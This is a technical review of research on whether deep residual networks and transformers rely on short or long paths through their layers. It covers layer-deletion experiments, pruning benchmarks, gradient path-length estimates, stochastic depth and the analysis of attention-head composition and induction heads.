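*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, on a million tokens of text. The experiments deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original models' top predictions, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of these layers matters less than their presence.

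The ends of the network were far more fragile. Removing the first layer made a model spread its predictions over many tokens and left it almost useless. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, since it prepares the vectors that all later layers were trained to process. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traced the importance of the last layer to its MLP sublayer. Deleting the whole last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35, and deleting only its attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. The paper suggests that this MLP is in effect part of the output step that scores the possible next tokens.

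Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes. They left the first and last layers of Llama2-7B alone and, without retraining, altered a stretch of middle layers in six ways. From least to most harmful, these were:

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on the paths through them |
|---|---|
| Run all from the same input, average the outputs, repeat in a loop | Up to one layer per round of the loop |
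| Run in random order | All lengths remain, in a new order |
| Run in reverse order | All lengths remain, in the opposite order |
| Run all from the same input and average, once | At most one of these layers per path |
| Skip them | None of these layers |
| Replace each with a copy of the central layer | All lengths remain, but through the wrong layers |

The single parallel run comes closest to testing short paths directly, because no layer in the group receives another's output. It worked better than skipping the group, so the layers contribute something useful even without one another. Running the layers in reverse order worked even better. But averaging the outputs of ten layers, for example, also cuts each layer's update to a tenth of its normal size, so the parallel run tests a weakened version of the short-path network.

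Looping partly repairs this because each round adds the updates again, and it also lets layers act on one another's results. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, which fits either explanation. Sun and colleagues also found that Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### Removing many layers at once

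Deleting layers is useful in practice because a shallower model takes less compute to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed a block of consecutive layers from models with 32 to 80 layers. They chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, then usually repaired the resulting mismatch with a small amount of fine-tuning, which they call healing.

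Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed nearly level as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came after removing 45–55% of layers for Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and about 20% for Qwen models. Healing moved this point only slightly.

Before healing, the loss on ordinary text rose sharply at about the same point as the MMLU score collapsed. After healing, it rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed, even where MMLU had already fallen to chance. So a flat MMLU score doesn't mean that the removed layers did nothing.

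Men and colleagues removed the layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, whether or not those layers were consecutive. They took nine of the 32 layers out of Llama2-7B and tested it on 13 benchmarks without fine-tuning. The damage was uneven, as four of the results show.

| Test | Intact | Nine layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a text | 71.6 | 74.7 |
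| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum, writing a summary | 19.4 | 0.7 |

In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers left MMLU at 43% but raised perplexity from 8 to 41. Removing a quarter of the layers did less damage to the larger Llama2-13B, whose XSum score fell from 23.5 to 17.6.

Fine-tuning makes such results harder to interpret, because a fine-tuned model's score shows what a shallower network can relearn, which may differ from what the original did. Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring similarity. This did badly at first but nearly matched their main method after fine-tuning. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, even removing a random 25% of layers was competitive. When 50% were removed, a careful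 choice of layers kept 42% of performance and a random choice kept 21%.

### Knowledge and arithmetic

Deleting or rearranging layers harms a model's mathematical ability sooner than its factual knowledge. When Gromov and colleagues tested pruned versions of Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, performance fell with any amount of pruning. Sun and colleagues likewise found the steepest declines on GSM8K and on ARC, which consists of science questions. When layers were run in parallel, performance collapsed on GSM8K but declined gradually on every other benchmark.

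The difference could come from the length of the answer. A model has to write out a solution to a word problem, whereas MMLU usually requires only a comparison between four options. If a damaged model has a 95% chance of matching the original on each token, independently, it has only a 0.6% chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly. Many changed tokens are harmless, but errors have more chances to accumulate in long answers.

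The evidence on this explanation conflicts. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's MMLU score stayed fairly level under pruning even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Only the earliest layers mattered when they scored MMLU by comparing the likelihoods of the options, but deleting middle or deep layers also caused substantial drops when the models had to generate their answers. Both findings may be right, since the models are of different sizes and generations.

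To test arithmetic separately from writing, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B clearly reduced accuracy. These failures matched drops on GSM8K, and the text around the errors often remained fluent. In one example, a pruned model set up a problem about chickens correctly but computed 32 × 6 as 364. The parallel version of Llama2-7B that Sun and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake, choosing the right calculation but getting the product wrong.

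Shrestha and colleagues also found that deleting layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B sharply increased unmatched brackets in code, while summarization still worked after most single-layer deletions. The critical layers differed between models and tasks. Song and colleagues found several critical layers for GSM8K in Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, the final layer. The worst deletions lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and removing certain single attention heads in layer 35 lowered it by about 60. By contrast, a task that requires only looking up a stored pair of items depended almost entirely on the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

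Retraining didn't fully undo the damage. After removing a quarter of the layers, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GSM8K solutions generated by its unpruned version. Llama recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. More extensive training might close the gap, and they don't rule out full recovery. They also examined a Llama model that its developers had cut to half depth and retrained on about 94 billion tokens, and it still did poorly on simple arithmetic.

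These results make it hard to call a layer redundant without naming the task. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes recent work in which the layers that looked redundant in Llama and Qwen models changed with the objective used to select them. The results also limit the short-path view, since a model can still answer knowledge questions after losing many layers but fails at arithmetic after losing one. However, a task that fails when one layer is removed doesn't necessarily use long paths, because it may depend on a single essential layer on a short path.

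### From robustness to short paths

Deleting a block removes every path through it, long or short. In the 54-block network, removing one block destroys the only path of length 54 and one of the 54 paths of length one. If accuracy doesn't change, neither path was essential, but the result can't show whether long or short paths normally contribute more.

The surviving-path formula gives a partial answer, because deleting blocks removes a much larger share of long paths than of short ones. It also implies that if a network still works after losing d of its n blocks, with no retraining, then no path longer than n − d is necessary for the task. This bound is loose, because deleting ten blocks from the 54-block network leaves paths of up to 44 blocks. Llama-2-70B could lose about 40% of its 80 layers before its MMLU score collapsed, which still leaves paths of up to about 48 layers.

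Robustness to deleting and reordering layers isn't enough to show that a network relies on short paths, because a network that relies on long paths can also be completely robust. In a scalar model with 54 blocks that each multiply their input by 3, a = 2 and the mean path length is 36. If a classifier uses only the sign of the output, deleting ten blocks divides the output by about 59,000 but never changes its sign, and reordering the blocks doesn't change the output at all. No trained network is this simple, because real blocks do different things in many dimensions.

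Gromov and colleagues argue that a network is robust to deleting a layer if that layer changes the residual stream so little that the next layer receives almost the same input. This explanation is compatible with the short-path view, since smaller updates also shorten the mean path length in the scalar model, but it doesn't require separate paths.

High similarity between the stream before and after a layer is weak evidence that the layer's update is unimportant. If every update had the same length and was orthogonal to all the others, the stream before and after the 32nd layer would still have a cosine similarity of 0.98, because 31 earlier updates had accumulated. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, make the same point about their measure of effective depth, which summarises how similar the stream is at different layers. They warn against reading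 a low value as a sign of unused layers, because the measure stays below 2 at any depth even when the updates are completely unrelated.

Functional tests and similarity measures can also lead to different choices of which layer to remove. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer chosen by a standard similarity measure raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the layer chosen by testing how well it tolerated a swap raised it by 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%.

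Redundancy could also explain the robustness, even if the network relies on long chains of steps. Suppose the 54-block network needed 18 successive steps and had three copies of each, any one of which was enough. Deleting one or two blocks would do no harm. All 18 steps would still be available 91% of the time after ten random deletions, and 38% of the time after twenty. If the network had a 6% error rate when intact and guessed when a step was missing, its average error would be about 13% after ten deletions and 58% after twenty. This is broadly the pattern that Veit and colleagues reported.

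Layers are unlikely to be exact copies of one another, at least in language models. When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the central one, performance fell to chance faster than under any other change they tested, so those layers must do different things. Partial redundancy is more plausible. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention heads that focus on the start-of-text token are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing one usually makes little difference. Models may therefore contain some parts that do very little alongside distinct parts that are necessary.

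Averages can hide the cases that need long compositions of layers. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may conceal effects on particular kinds of token. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia replaced one layer with another and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For layers 4 and 6, the average over 100 prompts was 0.042, but the largest value was 1.00.

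Multiple-choice tests can conceal damage even on the questions they cover. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed this by deleting individual weights instead of layers. It looked at Swahili questions that Qwen3-8B had originally answered correctly both in writing and as multiple choice. For 39% of them, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still picked it from a list. In English, the figure was 12%. In these cases the correct first token had typically fallen to third or fourth in the model's ranking, so the model had usually not lost the answer completely. High average scores are therefore good evidence about typical predictions, but the tests on arithmetic and generation are needed to find the exceptions.

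Later layers may also compensate for a missing one. Lad and colleagues cite studies of self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the effect of a removed component, and they take this as evidence for parallel routes through the network. Self-repair does require an alternative route, but the intact network may have used a longer route that the alternative replaced only after the removal. Lad and colleagues also did not measure how much self-repair took place in their own deletions. A harmless deletion therefore shows that the network can work without a block, but not how much the intact network used it.

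## Gradients by path length, and training with only short paths

Gradients, unlike the effects of deletions, can be measured path by path in an intact network. Veit and colleagues used them to estimate how much of the training signal travels along paths of each length, and their claim that the effective paths are short is based on this estimate.

### One path at a time

Veit and colleagues ran a batch of training images forward through all 54 blocks of the trained network. They then chose k blocks at random and sent the gradient backwards from the loss. At the k chosen blocks, the gradient went only through the update, and at the other 54 − k it went only through the skip connection. It therefore reached the input along a single path of length k. They recorded the norm (the length of the gradient vector) at the input, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each k, using random batches.

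The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially with path length. But there are many more paths of medium length than short ones, so the total contribution of each length is the mean norm multiplied by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing.

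The forward pass used every block, so the measurement describes how small changes travel through the full network. It doesn't test whether a shallow part of the network could make the prediction alone.

### Adding up billions of gradients

Multiplying the mean norm by the number of paths gives the sum of the gradient norms, but the input receives the vector sum of the gradients. The norm of that vector sum equals the sum of the norms only if all the gradients point in the same direction. If the directions are random, the sum of N gradients of equal norm has only about √N times the norm of one of them.

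This makes a large difference when N is in the billions. In the scalar model, an update that multiplies the signal by 0.26 reproduces the range of 5 to 17 blocks. The table uses the same factor and gives the total gradient for each path length as a multiple of the direct path's gradient.

| Path length | Number of paths | Total if aligned | Total if directions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
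| 3 | 24,804 | 436 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3,757 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 96 billion | 35,134 | 0.11 |
| 17 | 47 trillion | 5,346 | 0.0008 |

If the gradients from different paths pointed in random directions, the largest total would be at length 3 instead of length 11, and the effective path length for the gradient would be much shorter than Veit and colleagues estimated.

Real gradients needn't fit either extreme, and even very slight alignment can greatly increase the total. If N vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine similarity of c, the norm of their sum is √(N + N(N−1)c) times the norm of each vector. With c at one in a million, the total for length 11 would be about 35 instead of 0.11, again well above the 2.8 for length 3. Veit and colleagues recorded norms but not directions, so we can't tell from their data which case applies. Their total for each length is an upper limit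 on the true total, but the length with the largest true total could be quite different from the length with the largest upper limit.

### Adding first and measuring afterwards

Everett avoids the problem by adding up all the paths of one length before taking the norm. Let S_k be the sum of the Jacobian terms for all paths of length k. With three blocks, S₁ is J₁ + J₂ + J₃, and S₂ is J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂. If every update has a multiplier β, the whole network's Jacobian is

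S₀ + βS₁ + β²S₂ + … + βᴸS_L

A 48-block network has 281 trillion paths, too many to add one by one. But a path of length k through the first m blocks must do one of two things at block m. If it skips the block, it is already a path of length k through the first m − 1 blocks. If it goes through the update, it extends a path of length k − 1. This gives the rule

S_k(m) = S_k(m−1) + J_m S_{k−1}(m−1)

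where the number in brackets is how many blocks the sum covers. For example, S₂(3) is J₂J₁ + J₃(J₁ + J₂), which matches the expression above. Starting from S₀ = I, about 1,200 matrix multiplications cover all 48 blocks. The resulting terms add up to the Jacobian that standard software computes, with a relative error of around 10⁻¹⁵.

Everett used this rule to compute the profile for 48 untrained MLP blocks without attention. Averaged over eight random draws of the weights and inputs, the profile peaks at length three with unscaled updates and at the direct path with scaled updates.

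The peak at length three depends on the assumption that the paths' contributions add like random vectors. Everett's formulas imply that in this network, the Jacobian of update ℓ is about 1/√(ℓ+1) times as large as the identity matrix of the skip connection. This ratio falls from 0.71 at the first block to 0.14 at the last, because normalising each update's input shrinks the update's Jacobian as the stream grows. If the contributions were all aligned, these ratios would put the peak at about nine instead.

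The same work also supports the idea that very deep networks need short paths to train. Everett compared networks that normalise only the input to each update with networks that normalise the stream after each addition, as early transformers did. Normalising after each addition keeps every update equally strong relative to the skip connection at every depth, which gives longer paths more weight. When trained on CIFAR-10 with standard initial weights, these networks reached only 18% accuracy at 192 blocks and chance level at 384, even with the best learning rate tried. The networks that normalised only the input trained successfully at every depth up to 384. Everett attributes the failures to the loss of rank along long paths.

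### What changes after training

A profile from random weights may not hold for a trained network. Everett tested the assumption of random directions on the MLP blocks of two GPT-2 models, with 12 and 24 layers. Before training, the sum of the blocks' Jacobians had exactly the norm that random directions predict. After training, the average cosine similarity between blocks was 0.18 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. The sums were 1.78 and 2.23 times the random prediction, while full alignment would give 3.26 and 4.59 times. These sums cover only the few paths of length one, so they don't give the totals for long paths, but they do show that training aligns the blocks to some extent.

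Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three trained language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they divided the norm of the update's Jacobian by the norm of the whole layer's Jacobian, which includes the skip connection. This ratio fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. If the update's Jacobian is roughly orthogonal to the identity, its norm is about 3.6 times the identity's in the early layers and 0.6 times in the late ones. Both figures are well above those for Everett's random network, which suggests that longer paths carry more of the gradient in a trained model. The comparison is loose because Llama's layers also contain attention, and because a few strongly amplified directions can make a Jacobian's norm large.

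Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all Llama's layers together. A perturbation at the input can point in any of 4,096 independent directions, but the product had an effective rank of only 6.7, so about seven directions accounted for most of its strength. The direct path alone would pass on all 4,096 equally, so the updates must either outweigh it or cancel most of it. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the product fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after, so this compression is mostly learned. They did not split the product by path length, so we can't tell from this result how many updates the dominant paths go through.

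### Cutting off long gradients during training

The gradient measurements don't show whether training needs the long paths. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, tested this by limiting the length of gradient paths during training. The forward pass ran the full network, but in the backward pass each block received only the gradient from paths through at most k of the updates after it. They wanted to speed up training, since an ordinary backward pass must process the blocks one after another.

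A 110-layer network with 54 blocks needed only k = 4 to match ordinary training on CIFAR-10. With k = 0, where the gradient reaches each block through skip connections alone, accuracy was still about 85%. Fagnou and colleagues compare this case to boosting, in which each new small model learns to correct the errors of those before it.

Successful training with only short paths is stronger evidence than the gradient norms that long paths are unnecessary. In the scalar model with a factor of 0.26, paths of up to four blocks account for less than 1% of the summed gradient norms that reach the input and about a third of those that reach the middle of the network, yet training succeeded without the longer paths. The gradients from long paths may mostly cancel. They may instead point in much the same direction as those from short paths, so removing them would make the gradient smaller but hardly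 change what the network learns.

Long paths became more important as training went on. Fagnou and colleagues compared the truncated gradient with the full one at different stages and found that a close match usually required a higher k near the end of training. They suggest that blocks first learn separately and later use one another's features. The direct gradient still made up a large part of the total norm throughout training.

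Transformers were harder to train this way. On a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, which has 24 sublayers, the method diverged at first. Fagnou and colleagues believe that the sublayers had learned to cancel part of what their skip connections carry. They fixed this by counting a fifth of each skip connection as part of the update, which leaves the full gradient unchanged but divides it differently among path lengths. After this change, setting k too low no longer stopped the model from learning, but it did raise the final loss. To fine-tune the language model RoBERTa, they counted four fifths of each skip connection as part of the update.

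For example, suppose each of the 24 sublayers has an update of −0.2 times its input. The whole stack then multiplies a signal by 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005. Adding up the paths from shortest to longest gives running totals of 1, −3.8, 7.2 and −9.0 for the first four lengths, so leaving out the long paths gives a very poor estimate. If we instead count a fifth of the skip connection as part of the update, the update becomes zero, and the direct path alone gives the exact answer. The same gradient can therefore appear to depend on many path lengths or on one, so any statement about the effective path length of a transformer's gradient depends on how we separate the skip connection from the update.

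### Training with some of the blocks missing

Another way to shorten the paths is to leave out blocks in the forward pass too. Veit and colleagues trained a new 54-block network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full model, and the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that training needs only the effective paths.

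"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" uses 23 blocks because the paths through them have an average length of 11.5, near the middle of the 5-to-17 range. But that range comes from weighting paths by their gradient, while 11.5 is an unweighted average. If gradients shrank along these paths as they did in the original network, the gradient-weighted average for 23 blocks would be only about 5. The experiment therefore doesn't reproduce the effective paths of the full network. If anything, it suggests that even shorter paths are enough, although blocks that train in smaller groups may also learn larger updates.

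Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, had already introduced a similar method. For each batch, block ℓ of L stays active with probability

1 − (ℓ/L)(1 − p)

so early blocks are almost always present, and the last block is present with probability p. They usually set p to 0.5, which leaves about 40 of 54 blocks active on average. At test time all the blocks run, with each update multiplied by its probability of having been active.

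On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error of a 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25% and cut training time by a quarter. With p at 0.2, 32 blocks were active on average, and the network reached the same error as ordinary training in 40% less time. Huang and colleagues also found larger gradients at the first block than in ordinary training, as expected if shorter paths help the gradient reach that block.

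The lower error may also come from regularisation, because dropping blocks at random discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. The method did not improve a 152-layer network on ImageNet (21.98% error with dropping, 21.78% without), where Huang and colleagues think model capacity may be a tighter limit than overfitting. Depth still helped networks trained this way. A 1,202-layer network reached 4.91% error, lower than the 110-layer version, with an average of about 450 active blocks in each batch.

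Hussain, Zaki and Subramanian (2023), in *The Information Pathways Hypothesis*, made a related argument about transformers. Information can pass from one token to another through many sequences of attention connections, and they propose that many of these pathways can be trained independently. They tested this on a 16-layer language model by letting each token attend to only a random sample of the others, mostly nearby ones, so that each training step used 25% of the possible connections. They restored full attention for the last tenth of training. The model's test perplexity was 17.60, compared with 17.98 for a model trained with full attention throughout. Without the final full-attention stage, the perplexity was 18.13.

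This supports the idea of an ensemble more than that of short paths. The method removes only connections between tokens, so all 16 layers ran at every step and paths of every length remained available. The result shows that a transformer can learn from a changing sample of routes between tokens, but not how many layers those routes need.

### Long computations from short gradients

These experiments show that deep residual networks can learn well when most of the training signal arrives by short paths, but not that the trained network computes its predictions mostly through short paths. Stochastic depth runs all the blocks at test time, and Fagnou and colleagues ran them all during training as well.

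Even k = 0 permits a long computation. The third block receives its gradient directly from the output, but its input still contains the first two blocks' results, which it can learn to use. The fourth block can then learn to use the third block's result, and so on. The first block's gradient omits only its effect on later blocks' updates, so the first block can't adjust its output to suit them. Everett makes a similar argument about networks trained with paths of a few blocks. If neighbouring layers learn to work together and gradually include the layers next to them, a long composition could form without any gradient passing through all of it.

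A small gradient can also have a large effect on what a network learns. Everett cites a study in which transformers that started with unusually small weights, and therefore received weak updates, learned to combine functions step by step, while those with larger weights memorised the answers. Shorter gradient paths early in training were therefore associated with more composition in the trained network.

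Leaving out random blocks during training makes it harder for a network to build one particular long chain of dependent blocks. With 23 of 54 blocks active, a given set of 12 is present together in only about one batch in 250,000. Training therefore provides little opportunity to make those 12 blocks depend on one another all at once, though such a chain could still build up from smaller groups. But a network trained with every block present can reach the same error rate by different means.

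### Networks that stay shallow

*Multi-Residual Networks* describes an experiment that limits path length in the finished network too. Each block adds several updates in parallel, all computed from the same input:

y = x + f¹(x) + f²(x) + … + fᵏ(x)

No path can go through two updates in the same block. A 14-layer network of this kind has six blocks, so its longest path has length six. With ten updates in each block, the network had as many parameters as a 110-layer residual network and reached 6.42% error on CIFAR-10. The two 110-layer residual networks in the comparison had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%.

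The paper treats this as evidence that an ordinary residual network is an ensemble, and attributes the result partly to the number of paths. It counts 2 to the power of the total number of updates, which would be 2⁶⁰ here. That count includes paths that go through several updates in one block, but a path can't go through more than one when the updates are parallel. Each block's Jacobian is the identity plus the sum of the ten update Jacobians, so there are 11 paths through a block and 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, through all six. The 110-layer network has 10 billion times as many. A large number of paths therefore can't explain why the shallow network does so well.

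The result shows that a network can reach this accuracy on CIFAR-10 without long chains of blocks, but not whether the 110-layer network uses them, since two networks can solve the same task differently. There was also a limit to how shallow the network could be. An eight-layer version with 23 updates in each of its three blocks had an error of 7.37%. In separate comparisons with matched parameter counts, an eight-layer network did clearly worse than a 24-layer residual network (9.28% error against 7.75%), a 20-layer network did about as well as a 68-layer one, and a 30-layer network slightly outperformed a 110-layer one (5.89% against 6.02%). The paper puts the minimum depth for matching deeper networks at about 20 layers for this dataset and type of block.

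It explains the pattern by proposing that effective path length grows more slowly than depth, so adding blocks eventually gives little benefit that adding width would not. But in the scalar model with a fixed factor, path length grows in proportion to depth. The proposal does fit Everett's formulas for untrained networks that normalise the input to each update. With random directions, doubling the depth from 48 to 96 blocks raises the average path length, weighted by squared contribution to the gradient, only from 3.0 to 3.7.

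## Isolating the output of short and long paths in transformers

Even if most of the gradient arrives through short paths, the trained network may still use long ones to make its predictions. In a transformer with attention but no MLPs, researchers can test this by splitting the output into one term per path and measuring how well the model predicts text without some of them.

### The path expansion of the logits

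An attention head determines which positions to copy from and transforms what it copies. To separate these two operations, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again on the same text with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the embeddings, so they split exactly into a sum over paths, without the remainder that jet expansions leave. The analysis ignores normalisation, which only adds a variable scale factor.

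As in the decomposition by Dong and colleagues, let X hold one embedding per row, let P_h contain the attention weights of head h, and let W_h transform what the head copies. If U is the unembedding matrix, the logits of a two-layer model are

XU + Σ P_h X W_h U + Σ P_j P_i X W_i W_j U

The first sum runs over all the heads in both layers. The second runs over every pair of a first-layer head i and a second-layer head j. With 12 heads in each layer, there is one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 two-head terms.

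Unlike the direct path, a single-head term can use an earlier token, but it is still fairly limited. In a one-layer model, a head that attends to an earlier "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". But how much it attends to "keep" depends on "keep" and the current word, while its effect on the prediction depends on "keep" and the next word, so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

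"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the two-head terms virtual attention heads, because each behaves like one head with the pattern P_j P_i and the transformation W_i W_j. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. In a deeper model, a virtual head could combine attention to the previous clause with attention to the subject of the clause. The number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head combinations with the cube, so these terms could matter together even if each is weak.

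### Removing paths one order at a time

Researchers can't simply switch off a virtual head, because its contribution exists only as part of the second head's output. Elhage and colleagues instead run the model several times and control what each head can read:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Every head now reads only embeddings, and the prediction comes from the direct path alone.
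3. Run it again with the same patterns. Add each head's output from the previous run to the stream, and save the new output. The prediction now includes the direct path and all the single-head terms.
4. Repeat. Each further run adds paths that go through one more head.

For example, suppose the embedding is the number 1, and each of two layers has one head that multiplies the stream by 0.5. The runs with fixed patterns then give:

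| Longest path included | First layer adds | Second layer adds | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The last row matches the full network, since 1.5² = 2.25. In a real model, the difference in loss between one run and the next shows how much the newly added paths improve the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads had a "pretty small marginal effect" in a two-layer, attention-only language model. So nearly all of the improvement came from the direct path and single-head terms, and the second layer's heads mattered more than the first layer's. They did not test larger models, where they warn that virtual heads may be much more important.

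The result also depends on adding the short paths first. Suppose single heads and virtual heads would each reduce the loss by 1.0 on their own, and by 1.2 together. The procedure would attribute 1.0 to the single heads and only 0.2 to the virtual heads, although the two groups are equally useful. It measures how much the long paths reduce the loss once the short ones are in place, which may be less than they would reduce it on their own.

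### Induction heads

A more serious limitation comes from fixing the attention patterns. Suppose a name consists of two tokens, A and B, and has already appeared once in a text. When A appears again, the model should predict B. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models do this with a pair of heads:

- In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from B to A. It adds information to the stream at B's position that the token before it was A.
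- In the second layer, an induction head at the new A searches for a position whose preceding token was A. It finds B, copies B's embedding and raises B's logit.

The induction head copies information directly from B's embedding, so this copying is a single-head term of length one in the path expansion. But the induction head can attend to B only because of the previous-token head's output. The prediction therefore needs two layers in succession, and one-layer models don't form induction heads.

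This is K-composition, in which an earlier head affects the keys that a later head searches through. In Q-composition, the earlier head affects the query, which determines what the later head searches for. In V-composition, it affects what the later head copies. Only V-composition creates virtual heads, and the order-by-order procedure measures only this kind. The saved attention patterns already include the effects of the other two. Elhage and colleagues say that their result has no bearing on Q- and K-composition, and they suggest that variants of the procedure could isolate each of them.

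The hidden part was essential in their model. They gave it sequences of random tokens, each repeated three times, so that general knowledge of language wouldn't help. The induction heads still found the earlier copies. The importance of the second layer's single-head terms also suggests that composition matters, because if those heads used only the embeddings, they would have no advantage over heads in the first layer.

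Gradients can miss this dependence too. When an induction head attends almost entirely to one position, a small change in the key hardly affects its attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient-based method would give little credit to the token before that position, even though the head used that token to find the position.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through a model's internal features, have a similar gap. They show what information moves between positions but omit the computation that determines where heads attend, as Transformer Circuits Thread explained in 2025.

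*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces some of these missing links in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The method connects each earlier head to the later heads whose attention scores it directly affects. These connections generally lay on routes that affected GPT-2's performance on the task, so computing attention patterns was part of the solution. This is evidence that heads compose, but the connections don't show how much of the output comes from paths of each length.

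Elhage and colleagues also estimated composition from the weights alone, by comparing what each first-layer head writes with what each second-layer head reads. At first they found only K-composition, all of it with one previous-token head. In 2023 they published a correction because a software bug had made them calculate the wrong quantity. The corrected figure shows more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only that figure, so it doesn't change the finding that virtual heads have a small effect on the loss.

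### Testing paths by themselves

Dong and colleagues tested whether individual paths can solve a task without the rest of the network. Because of rank collapse, they expected longer paths to do worse. They trained six-layer networks on three tasks:

| Task | Data | Heads per layer | Accuracy of length-one paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise random binary labels for each token | 500 English sentences of 128 tokens | 2 | Above 0.8 |
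| Sort letters alphabetically | Sequences of 8 letters from an alphabet of 10 | 2 | Above 0.6 |
| Identify which points lie on the convex hull, the outer boundary of a set | Sets of 10 points in a plane | 3 | Above 0.65 |

They trained each network with all its paths active. Then they drew random samples of paths of a given length, added up the outputs of each sample, normalised the sum and used it to make the prediction. Longer paths did little better than guessing. The direct path contained no useful information about the tasks, probably because it can't combine information from different tokens. Changing the size of the networks did not change the trend.

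Dong and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths". Their results show that some short paths carry useful information by themselves, at least on these tasks. But the tasks are small and artificial, and none requires predicting ordinary text. The memorisation test uses random labels to exclude generalisation.

Random sampling also puts long paths at a disadvantage. A six-layer network with two heads per layer has the following numbers of paths:

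| Path length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 1 | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 |

A sample of ten paths of each length would include most of the paths of length one but only 4% of the 240 paths of length four. This matters if long paths are weak individually but useful in sum. Suppose each path of length four adds 0.1 to the score of the correct answer, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With two possible answers, one path would be right 54% of the time, the sum of ten paths 62%, and the sum of all 240 paths 94%.

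Normalisation removes the size of the paths' output. A group of paths with a tiny output can score well if that output points in the right direction, even if it has almost no influence in the full network. The accuracies therefore don't measure what share of the network's output comes from paths of each length.

Like the order-by-order procedure, the test also has the problem that its attention patterns come from the full network. For sorting, the pattern of a head in the sixth layer might already reflect comparisons between letters, so we can't tell from the accuracy of a length-one path whether one layer would be enough for the task.

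### Limiting how far back a layer can read

The opposite approach removes short paths and keeps long ones. Joseph Miller altered GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, so that each sublayer could read only the outputs of the previous k sublayers instead of the whole residual stream. A model's effective layer horizon is the smallest k that leaves its performance essentially unchanged.

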